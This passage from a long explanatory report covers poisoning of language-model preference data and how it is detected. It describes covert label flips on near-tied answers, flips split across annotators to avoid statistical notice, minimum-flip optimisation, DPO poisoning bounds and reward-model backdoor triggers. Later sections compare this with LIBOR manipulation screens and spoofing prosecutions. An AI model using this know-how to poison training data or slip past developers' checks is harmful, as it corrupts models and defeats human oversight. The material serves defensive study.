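| Chance that two honest annotators disagree | 50% | 9% |
| Chance that an honest annotator contradicts a false label | 55% | 95% |

In the clear case, a false label has an unusually high loss, and a second annotator would almost certainly contradict it. In the near-tie, a second annotator would contradict a false label 55% of the time, but would also contradict an honest label 50% of the time. Because false labels are harder to detect on near-ties, Fu and colleagues chose pairs of similar overall quality for one of their attacks, calling such flips "more covert".

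Flipping only near-ties limits the attacker's influence. When Wang and colleagues dropped this restriction, the model gave longer answers on 82% of prompts instead of 73%, but harmful answers rose to 16.7%, which a developer would be more likely to notice. Pathmanathan and colleagues did the opposite of RankPoison, flipping the pairs on which a clean model agreed most strongly with the annotators. Those flips had a strong effect, but a second annotator would also contradict them most often.

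Flipped labels that look innocent one at a time may still form a pattern. Suppose an annotator judges 200 near-ties, and honest people choose the longer answer half the time. The expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a count of 140 is more than five standard deviations too high. But if 20 annotators each judge 200 near-ties and split those 40 extra choices, each has a count of about 102, which is unremarkable. Even their combined total of 2,040 out of 4,000 is only 1.3 standard deviations above the expected figure. The developer also has to suspect length in particular to run this test, and some honest people prefer longer answers.

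### The fewest false labels that can steer a model

The experiments show that certain attacks work, but attacks that flip fewer preference labels might have the same effect. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) calculate the smallest number of flips that would produce the same reward model as a given attack. They begin with a simplified reward model that scores an answer as a weighted sum of fixed numerical features, so training adjusts only the weights.

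For pair i, let dᵢ be the difference between the two answers' features and θᵢ the share of annotators who prefer the first answer. Training settles on weights for which the predicted shares pᵢ satisfy

Σ pᵢdᵢ = Σ θᵢdᵢ.

The labels affect the trained model only through the sum on the right, so two different sets of labels with the same sum produce the same model. The cheapest attack therefore solves

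minimise Σ |ζᵢ|, subject to Σ ζᵢdᵢ = Σ (θᵢᴬ − θᵢᴼ)dᵢ and 0 ≤ θᵢᴼ + ζᵢ ≤ 1.

Here θᵢᴼ is the honest share, θᵢᴬ is the share under the original attack, and ζᵢ is the change that the cheaper attack makes to pair i.

Suppose length is the only feature, and an attacker has flipped four labels in favour of answers that are each 100 words longer than their rivals. Flipping one label in favour of an answer that is 400 words longer changes the sum by the same amount, so it produces an identical trained model with one false label instead of four. Kusaka and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of labels an attacker must flip. With a single feature, the bound is the required change in the sum divided by the largest difference in any pair. Here that is 400/400 = 1, so no attack can achieve this change with fewer flips. The same reasoning could help a developer decide which labels to get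 second opinions on, since a single false label has the most influence when the feature difference in its pair is large.

With thousands of features, the attacker has to match thousands of sums at once, and can flip fewer labels only when the dataset is much larger than the number of features. The researchers applied their method to the 5% of labels flipped by RankPoison, using models with 3,072 to 5,120 features. The method needed 8–13% fewer flips on a dataset of about 74,000 pairs and 20–30% fewer on one of about 161,000 pairs, but no fewer on one of 3,820 pairs. The largest reduction, 30%, lowered the flipped share from 5% to about 3.5%, but also halved the attack's effect on answer length. The theory is only approximate because the features change during training.

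Collecting several labels per pair does not prevent this attack if the developer just averages them. In simulations, the share of labels that the attacker had to flip hardly depended on the number of annotators per pair. More annotators even let the attacker match the target more exactly, because the share preferring an answer could take more values. The extra labels still raise the total number of labels the attacker must flip, and they let the developer look for disagreement among annotators.

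Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who can invent whole pairs. "Policy" is the technical term for the behaviour that a model learns, here the probability that it gives each answer. The attacker wants the trained policy π to come within a distance ε of a target policy π†, using as few added pairs as possible:

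minimise |D|, subject to ‖π† − π(H ∪ D)‖ ≤ ε,

where H is the honest dataset, D is the set of added pairs, and |D| is their number. For DPO with no honest data at all, they prove that the attacker needs at least

2⌈(λ / 0.557)(s − t)²⌉ pairs.

In this formula, s is the distance between the parameters of the starting and target models, t is the error the attacker will accept, and λ is the strength of a training penalty on moving away from the starting model. The half-brackets mean rounding up. With λ = 1 and t = 1, a target at distance 5 requires 58 pairs, and one at distance 10 requires 292. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the distance, so small changes in behaviour require disproportionately few.

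This guarantee weakens in realistic conditions, where some of the data are honest. The proof subtracts the number of honest pairs from the lower bound, so with tens of thousands of pairs the bound will often be negative and guarantee nothing. Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the starting model, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues found DPO more vulnerable. The two results concern different attackers, since Nika and colleagues assume one who can construct any pair the attack requires. Their most efficient attacks consist of many pairs with identical feature differences, which a search for near-duplicates might expose.

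### Consistency checks that could apply

A developer could have a second person label some of the pairs. In Rando and Tramèr's dataset, the same annotator chose each prompt and ranked its answers, and they note that splitting these tasks between two people would be more robust. Random assignment is important because coalition members who can choose their own tasks can confirm each other's false labels. If a coalition supplies 5% of all labels and the developer assigns second labels at random, there is only a 5% chance that another member will check a given false label. Duplicate labels work best for catching flipped labels on pairs where one answer is clearly better, and reveal very little when the two answers are nearly tied.

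A different check examines the trained reward model. Shen and colleagues' contrast instructions take two similar prompts, each with an answer that suits it, and swap the answers. A sound reward model should score each answer higher under its own prompt. A model poisoned to favour a brand might prefer the answer that mentions the brand under both prompts. Unpoisoned reward models also make mistakes on this test, so the developer would need to look for errors that repeatedly favour the same name or feature.

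To check for a backdoor, a tester could keep the two answers fixed and add a phrase to the prompt that should make no difference. Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that the effect would be large if the phrase were the trigger. With 10% of the data poisoned, the reward model was right 74% of the time without the trigger and 27% with it. However, the tester would have to guess the trigger or come close. In one of Fu and colleagues' attacks on Llama 3, the original trigger lowered a helpfulness score by 48 points, while six paraphrases lowered it by between 2 and 19. Searching the data for strange words can miss triggers that are ordinary sentences, but it may force attackers to use weaker triggers. With Llama 3, an ordinary question raised mentions of Tesla by 6 points, while an out-of-place phrase raised them by 94.

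Some effects of poisoning are visible only by comparison with a clean model. Wang and colleagues' clean reward model preferred the longer answer in 41.5% of test pairs, and their poisoned model did so in 50.2%. Without the clean model's rate for comparison, 50.2% would suggest that the poisoned model had no preference about length.

Comparing reward models trained on different groups of annotators could supply such a baseline. If a coalition is concentrated in one group, that group's model should score certain answers differently from the other models. Dividing annotators by recruitment agency, sign-up date or country would work better than dividing them at random, which would often spread the coalition across all the groups and give every model a similar bias. However, honest differences between these groups would also appear in the scores. The comparison would also miss a backdoor unless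 the prompts included its trigger, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally without it.

### Experiments without annotators

None of these poisoning experiments assigns the false labels to particular people, so they cannot test for coordination between accounts. Rando and Tramèr alter a random subset of conversations, Wang and colleagues select pairs from the whole dataset, and Baumgärtner and colleagues add pairs with no author. Kusaka and colleagues allow several labels per pair in their calculations, but track only the share of annotators who choose each answer.

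Leaving out the annotators can also make an attack look easier than it is. RankPoison chooses its pairs from the entire dataset, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might have access to only a small part. If a developer assigned each pair to one annotator at random, a coalition with 20% of the accounts would receive about a fifth of the pairs RankPoison selects. It could then flip about 1% of the dataset instead of the full 5%, unless it also flipped less effective pairs.

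MultiPref, which Huang and colleagues used to test reliability weights, is a suitable public dataset because it identifies its annotators and has several judgments per pair. Researchers could simulate an attack in which some annotators share a target and can flip only their own labels, then test whether agreement between accounts exposes them. The researchers could use the honest annotators' labels to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

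### Votes on a deployed model's answers

Developers can also collect preferences from the public by asking users to vote on a chatbot's answers. Rando and Tramèr warn that curating preference data may become even harder if developers automatically train models on feedback from millions of untrusted users. Much like their simulated annotator, such a user chooses the prompt and judges the answer, often with nobody else seeing either. Besides distorting leaderboard rankings, false votes can change the answers that other users receive if developers train on them.

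Public votes already enter preference datasets indirectly. The larger dataset in *Best-of-Venom* derives its preference pairs from Reddit upvotes and downvotes. However, Baumgärtner and colleagues added complete preference pairs rather than individual votes, so their experiment does not show how many false votes would produce the same effect.

A developer could ask hired annotators to judge some of the same answers without seeing the users' votes. Checking several votes from each suspicious account would reveal more of a small coalition's false votes than checking a random sample. If 5,000 of a million votes were false, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about five of them. In clear cases like the one above, hired annotators would contradict about one in ten of an honest user's votes, but more than nine in ten of the votes from an account that always voted falsely. An account that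 usually voted honestly, and falsely only on near-ties, would still look much like any other user.

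## LIBOR: bank submissions checked against other prices

A developer who suspects false preference labels can usually compare them only with other people's labels. Investigators of the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), a benchmark interest rate that financial markets have since abandoned, could compare bankers' reports with market prices, which are much more expensive to falsify. At LIBOR's height, more than $300 trillion in business loans, mortgages, derivatives and other contracts depended on it, so a change of even one basis point (0.01 percentage points) could move a lot of money from one side of a contract to the other.

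### How the panel set the rate

Every working day the British Bankers' Association, a trade body, asked a panel of large banks what interest rate each would have to pay to borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m. It asked about ten currencies and several loan lengths. Sixteen banks answered for the US dollar. The association's agent discarded the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the other eight. A bank didn't have to show that it had borrowed at the rate it submitted, and often it had taken out no such loan. Its submission was an opinion based on recent borrowing, prices in related markets and brokers' estimates.

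Youle (2014), in *Essays on Libor Manipulation*, lists the sixteen submissions for three-month dollar loans on 17 December 2007:

| Discarded as lowest | Averaged | Discarded as highest |
|---|---|---|
| 4.90, 4.91, 4.92, 4.92 | 4.93, 4.93, 4.94, 4.94, 4.94, 4.95, 4.95, 4.95 | 4.97, 4.97, 4.98, 5.03 |

The average was 4.94125%. If one of the banks at 4.95 had submitted 4.92 instead, a 4.92 would have replaced a 4.95 among the middle eight, lowering LIBOR by about 0.4 basis points to 4.9375%. Submitting 4.50 would have had the same effect, because the rule would have discarded the 4.50 and another bank's 4.92 would have moved into the middle eight. Discarding the extremes therefore limits the effect of one false report but doesn't eliminate it. Five banks acting together face no such limit, because the rule discards only four submissions at each end.

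The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025) describes an example from November 2005. Deutsche Bank's submitter was planning to give 4.29% for one-month dollar loans. A colleague in New York then wrote that the bank's traders would prefer a higher rate, because they were due to receive LIBOR-based payments on about $15 billion. The submitter gave 4.295%. The other seven submissions in the middle eight were all 4.29%, so the published rate was 4.29063% instead of 4.29%. Over one month, that increase is worth about $7,800 on $15 billion.

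### Two reasons to misreport

Some banks submitted rates that were too low so that they would look healthy, a practice bankers called "lowballing". Lenders charge more to a bank that might fail, and the association published each bank's submission, so a high figure was a public sign of weakness. On 29 November 2007, Barclays' submitters believed the right figure for one loan period was 5.50%, about 20 basis points above the other banks' figures. After a discussion with senior managers, they submitted 5.30% to match another bank.

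Others wanted to profit from contracts whose payments depended on LIBOR. Such a bank might want a higher rate one week and a lower one the next, depending on its contracts. It submitted a false rate for LIBOR and made its profit on the contracts. Traders can similarly manipulate one market to profit in a linked one, as with shares and index options.

These motives lead to different patterns of misreporting. A bank that wants to look healthy cares about its own submission, even if the rule discards it, and may understate its costs by tens of basis points for months. If a bank is instead trying to profit on its contracts, it cares only about the average. Its false reports may be tiny, and may be too high on some days and too low on others, so they can cancel out over time. Comparing submissions with other prices is much better at detecting misreporting by banks that want to look healthy.

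### Four comparisons with other prices

A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's default, so its price reflects how risky the market thinks it is to lend to them. If a riskless loan pays 2% and insuring a loan to a certain bank costs 1% a year, lenders should charge that bank about 3%. In May 2008, *Wall Street Journal* reporters used this reasoning and found that banks' submissions had been too low for their swap prices since January, as Abrantes-Metz and Sokol (2012) recount in *Lessons from LIBOR for Detection and Deterrence of Cartel Wrongdoing*. Snider and Youle (2010) found that when a bank's swap price changed, its submission and its rank in the panel hardly responded. However, the swaps market had its own problems during the crisis, and Hou and Skeie (2014) point out in *LIBOR* that swap prices and borrowing costs should move together only if they cover similar periods.

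Another comparison was between LIBOR and the Eurodollar bid rate, which is what dealers offer to pay for dollar deposits held outside the United States. LIBOR was meant to be the rate that lenders ask, so it should be higher than the bid. Before August 2007, banks' submissions were 6 to 12 basis points above the bid rate. LIBOR then fell below it, and Youle reports that it stayed 10 to 40 basis points below until late summer 2011. If both rates were accurate, a bank could have borrowed at LIBOR and lent at the bid rate for a sure profit. That should not be possible for four years, so at least one of the rates probably did not describe loans that banks could really get. The gap closed soon after an announcement that the Swiss bank UBS was cooperating with antitrust authorities, and Youle thinks this suggests that a cartel was breaking down.

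During the crisis the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, auctioned short-term loans to banks. Unlike a LIBOR submission, a winning bid committed the bank to pay. A bank that could borrow elsewhere at 3% would have little reason to bid 3.2% at the auction. Kuo, Skeie and Vickery (2012), whose results Youle summarises, compared LIBOR submissions with these bids and with interbank loans that they inferred from payment records. Submissions were 10 to 30 basis points below the comparison rates just after the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. At other times, the difference was not statistically significant. This result suggests that banks understated their borrowing costs in two short periods, whereas the Eurodollar comparison suggests that they did so for four years.

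Snider and Youle also compared each bank's dollar submissions with its submissions in other currencies. A bank that fails will default on its yen loans as well as its dollar loans, so a risky bank should pay more than a safe one in both. Suppose bank A submits 10 basis points more than bank B for yen loans, but 5 less for dollar loans. Comparing the two banks removes anything that affects all yen rates or all dollar rates, leaving a gap of 15 basis points to explain. *Libor Litigation and the Role of Screening* (Abrantes-Metz, 2011) reports that Snider and Youle found that neither the other currencies nor other measures of cost could easily account for the dollar submissions. The gap could still have an innocent cause, since a Japanese bank may have cheaper access to yen than to dollars. A bank that understated its costs equally in every currency would pass this check.

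### The low-variance screen

A screen is a statistical test that picks out cases for investigation. In August 2008, Abrantes-Metz and three co-authors released a study that screened LIBOR for unusually low variation. Honest submissions should change with the market and differ somewhat between banks. A cartel has reason to keep its price steady because every change requires new coordination.

LIBOR hardly moved from at least January 2007 until the crisis began that August, although comparable rates did. For most of that time, most banks also submitted identical rates. In Youle's data for 2 January 2007, fifteen of the sixteen banks submitted 5.36% and the other submitted 5.355%. *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?* (Abrantes-Metz and Metz, 2012) describes this near-unanimity as the less well understood of the two anomalies, since the banks were supposed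 to submit without seeing each other's figures.

Honest banks could have produced much of the same pattern. Hou and Skeie note that markets expected the Federal Reserve's interest rate to remain stable around this time. Youle finds that the banks' default-swap prices were also very similar before the crisis. Rounding would have hidden many of the remaining differences, because banks gave about 65% of their submissions in whole basis points. For example, two banks with borrowing costs of 5.358% and 5.363% would both submit 5.36%.

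Abrantes-Metz wrote in 2011 that the study had found no evidence of material manipulation of LIBOR's level, and warned that screens can't prove wrongdoing. A year later, after Barclays admitted manipulation, Abrantes-Metz and Sokol argued that a bank or regulator using a screen would probably have noticed the anomalies, investigated and discovered the wrongdoing. The screen's statistical evidence was the same in both years, so the stronger conclusion depended on Barclays' admission.

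The screen is also badly suited to finding banks that understate their costs to look healthy. On 21 October 2008, five weeks after Lehman failed, the sixteen banks submitted eleven different figures, ranging from 3.50% to 4.10%. A search for identical submissions would have found little that day, even though the auction bids suggest that banks were understating their costs in this period.

### The bunching test

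Youle developed a test for the profit motive with Connan Snider. It begins with a simple model of what a bank gains and risks by misreporting:

payoff = vL − (δ/2)(q − c)²

Here L is LIBOR, q is the bank's submission and c is its true borrowing cost. The bank gains v for each unit that LIBOR rises, so v is negative if it profits from a lower rate. The last term represents the risk of detection, which grows with the square of the lie, and δ sets how costly that risk is. The bank's best submission is then

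q = c + (v / 8δ) × G(q),

where G(q) is the chance that q falls among the middle eight submissions. The 8 appears because each of those submissions counts for one eighth of the average.

The figures for 17 December 2007 illustrate this prediction. Suppose a bank with a true cost of 4.95% wants a lower LIBOR and has a good idea of what the others will submit. Lowering its submission reduces the average until the submission reaches 4.92%. Going below that only increases the risk of detection. If v/8δ is −0.02, the bank submits 4.93%. If it is −0.05, the bank would like to submit 4.90% but stops at 4.92%. A bank with a true cost of 4.94% and the same incentive also stops at 4.92%.

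Banks that want a lower LIBOR therefore bunch at the fourth-lowest of the other fifteen submissions, even when their costs and incentives differ. Banks that want a higher LIBOR bunch at the fourth-highest. Youle calls these the pivotal quotes. A bank that only wants to look healthy has no particular reason to submit either one.

Honest submissions can also cluster, so Youle estimated how much bunching to expect with a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each bank's submission from the whole panel's recent submissions. The model accounts for similar banks moving together, but not for a bank following whichever competitor is fourth-lowest. Suppose JPMorgan is usually fourth-lowest and Citigroup is usually close to it because their costs are similar. The model will predict that closeness, but if JPMorgan moves away, the model will not predict that Citigroup's submissions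 start to match those of the new fourth-lowest bank.

For each bank on each day, Youle measured how far the submission was from the lower pivotal quote, then measured the same distance for the model's predictions. If banks were stopping at that quote, few submissions should fall just below it.

| Period | Submissions up to 1 basis point below the pivot | Share predicted by the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
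| January 2005 – July 2007 | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| August 2007 – August 2008 | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| September 2008 – January 2009 | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| February – September 2009 | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| October 2009 – January 2011 | 10.7% | 10.8% |

The shortfall is statistically significant in every period except the last. Many of the missing submissions were exactly at the pivot or just above it, as the model predicts. In the early periods, almost every bank failed the test individually.

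The bunching test can detect much smaller shifts than a price comparison. To find a shift of half a basis point by comparing LIBOR with the Eurodollar bid rate, an investigator would have to know the normal gap between them, without manipulation, to within half a basis point. Before the crisis, that gap ranged from 6 to 12 basis points. The bunching test requires no outside price. It uses only which side of the pivot each submission falls on, and with sixteen banks and about 1,050 trading days, it can detect even a slight tendency for submissions to bunch at the pivot. In Youle's simulations, manipulation lowered LIBOR by an average of only 0.22 to 0.83 basis points, depending on how strong and frequent the banks' incentives were.

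The simulations also show how often the test flags honest banks. Twelve of the sixteen simulated banks sometimes manipulated the rate and four never did. The test had a nominal false positive rate of 5%. These are the results for 500 days of data:

| Incentive to manipulate | Manipulating bank flagged | Honest bank flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 11% |
| Medium | 60% | 29% |
| Weak | 42% | 23% |

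The false positive rate is too high because manipulators gather around honest banks. If an honest bank is fourth-lowest, manipulators move their submissions next to it, and the test cannot show which bank moved. The test also pools many days, so it rarely identifies a particular false submission. Its benchmark is also imperfect because the model is trained on submissions that may be false.

Some manipulation will not produce bunching. In November 2005, a senior Barclays trader who wanted a low rate wrote that the bank had to "get kicked out", meaning its submission should be low enough for the rule to discard it. A very low submission reduces the average as much as one at the pivot would, and the submitter doesn't have to guess where the pivot will be.

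Bunching doesn't show that banks conspired, either. Youle found that the timing of bunching was only loosely correlated across banks, and that some banks pushed the rate up while others pushed it down. Several banks may also have contracts that depend on LIBOR on the same date, which would give them the same motive even if they never communicated. Youle concludes that banks mostly acted separately and occasionally cooperated.

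### How far the rate moved, and whether a median would help

Bunching was strongest before the crisis, but it probably had little effect on LIBOR then. When fifteen banks submit 5.36%, a sixteenth can hardly move the average. In a second model, where banks are uncertain about each other's submissions, Youle estimates that LIBOR was largely accurate before the crisis. As submissions spread out, a manipulating bank could move the average more, and by October 2009 banks seeking profit had pushed the rate down by nearly 8 basis points.

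Youle used this model to test other ways of combining the submissions. For the third quarter of 2009, the simulated rate was 3.0 basis points too low under LIBOR's own rule, 4.7 too low with a plain average, and accurate with a median. UK regulators had considered a median and decided it would not help, but they had recalculated the rate from submissions banks had already made. Youle instead let the simulated banks change their submissions in response to the new rule. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the estimates depend on the assumed payoffs. For Barclays, the standard error of the estimated incentive was almost twice the estimate.

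### Innocent explanations in 2008

LIBOR could have moved away from similar rates without any false reports. From the second half of 2007, many banks stopped lending to each other for more than a few days, and interest rates became more volatile. Different benchmarks also relied on surveys of different banks. According to Hou and Skeie, the first public report of LIBOR's low level may have been a September 2007 newsletter by the research firm Wrightson ICAP. The firm attributed the low level to a shortage of loans and to banks being slow to change their submissions.

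Finadium, a consultancy, cites figures from Kuo, Skeie and Vickery showing that the number of three-month loans fell by more than 90% from before the crisis to its peak in late 2008. An honest submitter then had few loans on which to base a submission, and investigators had few against which to check it.

The economists Taylor and Williams (2008) found in *Further Results on a Black Swan in the Money Market* that LIBOR was still highly correlated with comparable rates, although persistent gaps had appeared. The correlation is not very reassuring, because it measures whether rates move together, not whether they are equal. If every bank had understated its borrowing cost by 20 basis points each day, the correlation would have been the same.

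### The admissions and the emails

Barclays settled with US and British authorities in June 2012 for about $454 million, and UBS settled that December for $1.52 billion. Regulators had opened their investigations after the price comparisons raised suspicion, but Hou and Skeie write that statistical evidence of wrongdoing was still hard to pinpoint in 2014. The evidence of intent came from the banks' internal messages.

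The messages showed what the bank would otherwise have submitted, which no outside price could show. On 13 March 2006, a Barclays submitter told a trader, "I am going 90 although 91 is what I should be posting," a difference of one basis point. The UK's financial regulator examined about 100 such requests and found that Barclays' submissions were consistent with them about 70% of the time. Some submissions would have gone in the requested direction anyway, so this figure does not measure how often requests changed a submission. Messages also implicated at least four other banks in helping Barclays' traders, which the bunching test had been unable to establish.

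In other messages, managers discussed how to protect the bank's reputation. On 29 November 2007, they said other banks were also submitting unrealistically low figures, and one manager reported this to the British Bankers' Association. Barclays later argued in its defence that its submissions were often among the four highest, so the rule discarded them. Hou and Skeie reply that a bank can submit one of the highest figures on the panel and still understate its own borrowing cost. Comparing Barclays only with the other banks would therefore have made it look unusually honest.

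### The courts and commercial influence

Britain's Serious Fraud Office prosecuted 20 people for trying to influence LIBOR or EURIBOR, the equivalent benchmark for the euro. Nine were convicted and 11 acquitted. In 2015 Tom Hayes, who had traded yen derivatives for UBS and Citigroup, received a 14-year prison sentence, which a court later reduced to 11 years. Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader, received four years in 2019 for conspiring to manipulate EURIBOR.

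In January 2022, a US appeals court reversed the convictions of Matthew Connolly and Gavin Black in a similar case. Connolly was the Deutsche Bank employee who had asked for a higher rate on behalf of traders with $15 billion at stake. Lawyers for Hayes and Palombo argued that the US court had read LIBOR's definition as allowing a bank to consider its own trading advantage. The Court of Appeal in London rejected their case in March 2024, but the UK Supreme Court quashed Hayes's and Palombo's convictions in July 2025.

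At Hayes's trial, the judge told the jury that if a submitter took any account of commercial interests, the submission could not be genuine or honest as a matter of law. The Supreme Court ruled that this was wrong. A submission was an opinion, so it was false only if the submitter did not hold that opinion. A jury could treat a commercial motive as evidence that the opinion was not genuine, but the judge could not order it to do so. The court also held that a bank could select a figure from a range of borrowing rates and did not have to report the cheapest rate available. Hayes had admitted asking for figures within that range that suited his trades, but denied asking for any that the submitters did not believe. The court said that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted him, and it did not declare him innocent.

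The ruling distinguishes a biased report from a false one. Suppose a submitter sincerely believes that any figure from 4.28% to 4.30% would be reasonable, and chooses 4.30% because it helps the bank's traders. Comparisons with other prices would not reveal the bias, since 4.30% is a reasonable answer. The bunching test might detect the motive if the bank repeatedly chose figures near the pivot, but it could not show that any of them was false. An annotator who always favours the same company in near-ties presents a similar problem.

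On 7 October 2026, the Court of Appeal also quashed the convictions of five former Barclays employees whose juries had received similar instructions. *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the Serious Fraud Office did not oppose their appeals. Two days later, the court quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader. *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that Bittar had pleaded guilty but argued on appeal that his plea rested on the wrong legal basis. Eight of the nine original convictions had now been overturned.

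## Spoofing prosecutions: orders checked against trades

An order on a futures exchange commits the trader, because anyone can accept it until the trader cancels it, whereas a LIBOR submission did not commit a bank to borrow at the rate it gave. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that others misread supply and demand. Investigators detect it by comparing the orders a trader shows with the trades the same trader makes.

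Exchanges publish an order book, which shows how many contracts people are bidding for or offering at each price. When offers far outnumber bids, many traders expect the price to fall and lower their own prices. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply can exploit this by placing a small genuine order to buy and much larger false orders to sell. Once the small order trades, the spoofer cancels the large ones.

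The US Congress made spoofing in futures markets a crime in 2010. The offence depends on what the trader intended when placing the order, since cancelling an order is legal and very common.

### The records and the measures

Checking orders against trades requires records of orders that never traded. CME Group (2012), which runs several large US futures exchanges, described a system that logged every order, change and cancellation to the millisecond. The system logged about 250 to 300 million messages a day, while CME's clearing house processed only about 7.5 million transactions, so trade records alone would have left out most of what traders did.

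Investigators can calculate several measures from these records. One is the fill rate, the share of a trader's orders that trade, calculated separately for small and large orders. Another is how long orders stay open before the trader cancels them. A third is the order-to-trade ratio, which often means the number of orders per trade, but in the case below meant the average size of a trader's orders divided by the average size of the trades.

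The ratio divides average order size by average trade size, so frequent cancellation does not in itself raise it. A trader who places 100 orders for five contracts each and cancels 98 of them has a ratio of 100%, because the average order and the average trade are both five contracts. If a trader instead places one order for five contracts and four for 50, and only the order for five trades, the ratio is 820%, because the average order is 41 contracts and the average trade is five.

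### From an alert to a referral

An unusual measure is a reason to review the trading, but it does not prove guilt. CME Group's *Disruptive Practices Prohibited* (2026) lists factors that its reviewers may consider, including the size of the orders relative to the market and to the trader's own position, the trader's history, and whether the trader could have managed the risk if every order had traded.

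The exchange sets no minimum time that an order must stay open to avoid suspicion, and a partial trade does not prove good faith. Traders may cancel a genuine order when circumstances change. They may also place orders at several prices to get an early place in the queue, then cancel some as the market moves. A fixed limit on cancellations would flag many people for these ordinary practices.

CME Group can find intent without a confession if a trader's conduct was "more likely than not" aimed at a prohibited effect. Some violations lead to a summary fine, while others go to the exchange's enforcement team, according to CME Group's *Market Surveillance*. That team often tries to settle first, according to CME Group's *Market Regulation*. If it can't settle, it asks the chief regulatory officer to issue charges and argues the case before a disciplinary committee. The Commodity Futures Trading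 Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, expects exchanges to finish an investigation within a year unless there are mitigating circumstances, according to a CFTC release.

Cornerstone Research's *Trends in CME Disciplinary Notices* counts 846 actions by CME Group from 2018 to 2024. Spoofing was the largest category, with 204 notices. The CFTC can also bring civil cases, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal ones, in which they must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt.

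### United States v. Coscia

Michael Coscia, a high-frequency trader, spoofed several futures markets for about ten weeks starting in August 2011. *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), in which the Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals upheld his conviction, describes one round of trading in copper.

Coscia first offered five contracts at 32,755 in the exchange's price units, slightly above the market. He then placed large bids at 32,740, 32,745 and 32,750, and the apparent demand helped him sell the five contracts at 32,755. Next he reversed the pattern, bidding for five contracts at 32,750 while offering a total of 184 at 32,770 and 32,765. The small bid traded and he cancelled the large offers. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders and making $1.4 million, or less than $100 a round.

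The jury heard these statistics from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE):

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fill rate on CME, large orders | 0.08% | 35.61% for Coscia's small orders |
| Fill rate on ICE, large orders | 0.5% | 52% for Coscia's small orders |
| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
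| Average order size ÷ average trade size | 1,592% | 91–264% for other traders |

The first two rows compare Coscia's orders only with each other, so they don't depend on how often other traders cancel. An ICE compliance director testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. An honest trader's large order might trade less often than a small one if its price were less attractive, but Coscia kept moving his large orders closer to the price of the small one.

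Checking only the cancellation rate would not have revealed this. Coscia placed 24,814 large orders and 6,782 small ones on ICE. At the fill rates in the table, about 88% of them did not trade. Coscia's lawyers put the usual cancellation rate for high-frequency traders at 98%, so by this measure his orders looked more genuine than a typical high-frequency trader's.

The timing of any single order is also weak evidence. A rule that flagged every large order lasting a second or less would catch over 99% of Coscia's large orders, but also 35% of those from other high-frequency traders. The statistics were persuasive because several measures agreed across a very large number of orders.

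They still did not show directly what Coscia intended, so prosecutors called Jeremiah Park, who had written Coscia's two trading programs. Park testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as the small order had fully traded. They also cancelled them if one of the large orders partly traded, although a trader who wanted the contracts would have welcomed a partial trade. In an earlier deposition, Coscia had explained the difference between the large and small orders by saying, "That's just how it was programmed."

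On appeal, Coscia argued that nothing tangible separated these cancellations from other traders'. The defence also argued that the orders were real, since other people could accept them and had done so thousands of times. The Seventh Circuit replied that Coscia's intent was different. It compared his orders with stop-loss orders, which trigger a sale once the price reaches a chosen level, and fill-or-kill orders, which the exchange cancels unless they trade in full immediately. Many such orders never trade, but the people who place them want them to trade if the conditions are right, whereas Coscia had designed his large orders to avoid trading.

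The court accepted that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but held that a rational jury could infer intent from all of it together. Coscia received a three-year prison sentence.

### JPMorgan

Coscia worked alone with custom software. At JPMorgan, numerous traders, including the heads of both trading desks, spoofed precious-metals and US Treasury futures from at least 2008 to 2016. They worked in New York, London and Singapore and placed hundreds of thousands of orders that they intended to cancel, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2020). The bank settled with the CFTC (2020) for $920.2 million, including $312 million in restitution and $172 million in surrendered profits.

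The spoofing went on for eight years even though people had noticed it. The CFTC found that the bank's own surveillance had produced alerts, that one of its traders had alleged misconduct, and that both CME and the CFTC had made inquiries. The bank did not investigate adequately, and some of its early answers misled the CFTC. In November 2014 the CFTC also recommended that NYMEX and COMEX, two of the exchanges where the bank's traders were spoofing, keep developing ways to detect it, according to FindKnowDo's *CME Group Issues Disciplinary Action against Spoofing*.

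Comparing each trader's orders with their trades can expose individual spoofers, but it can't show what they arranged with each other. Colleagues supplied evidence of such arrangements at the trial of three former JPMorgan metals traders. Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal* recounts testimony that the defendants had taught co-workers to spoof. Before a compliance review, one defendant had also coached a witness to say that they had intended to trade every order. An investigator who relied on interviews would have heard the same innocent explanation from several people.

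Surveillance also fails if the records are incomplete. In May 2024 the CFTC fined a JPMorgan subsidiary $200 million over alleged gaps in its surveillance of billions of client orders. *The Role of Supervisory Failure Claims in the Regulatory Toolkit* (2025), a paper from the futures industry's trade body, FIA, cites the case.

### How spoofers adapted

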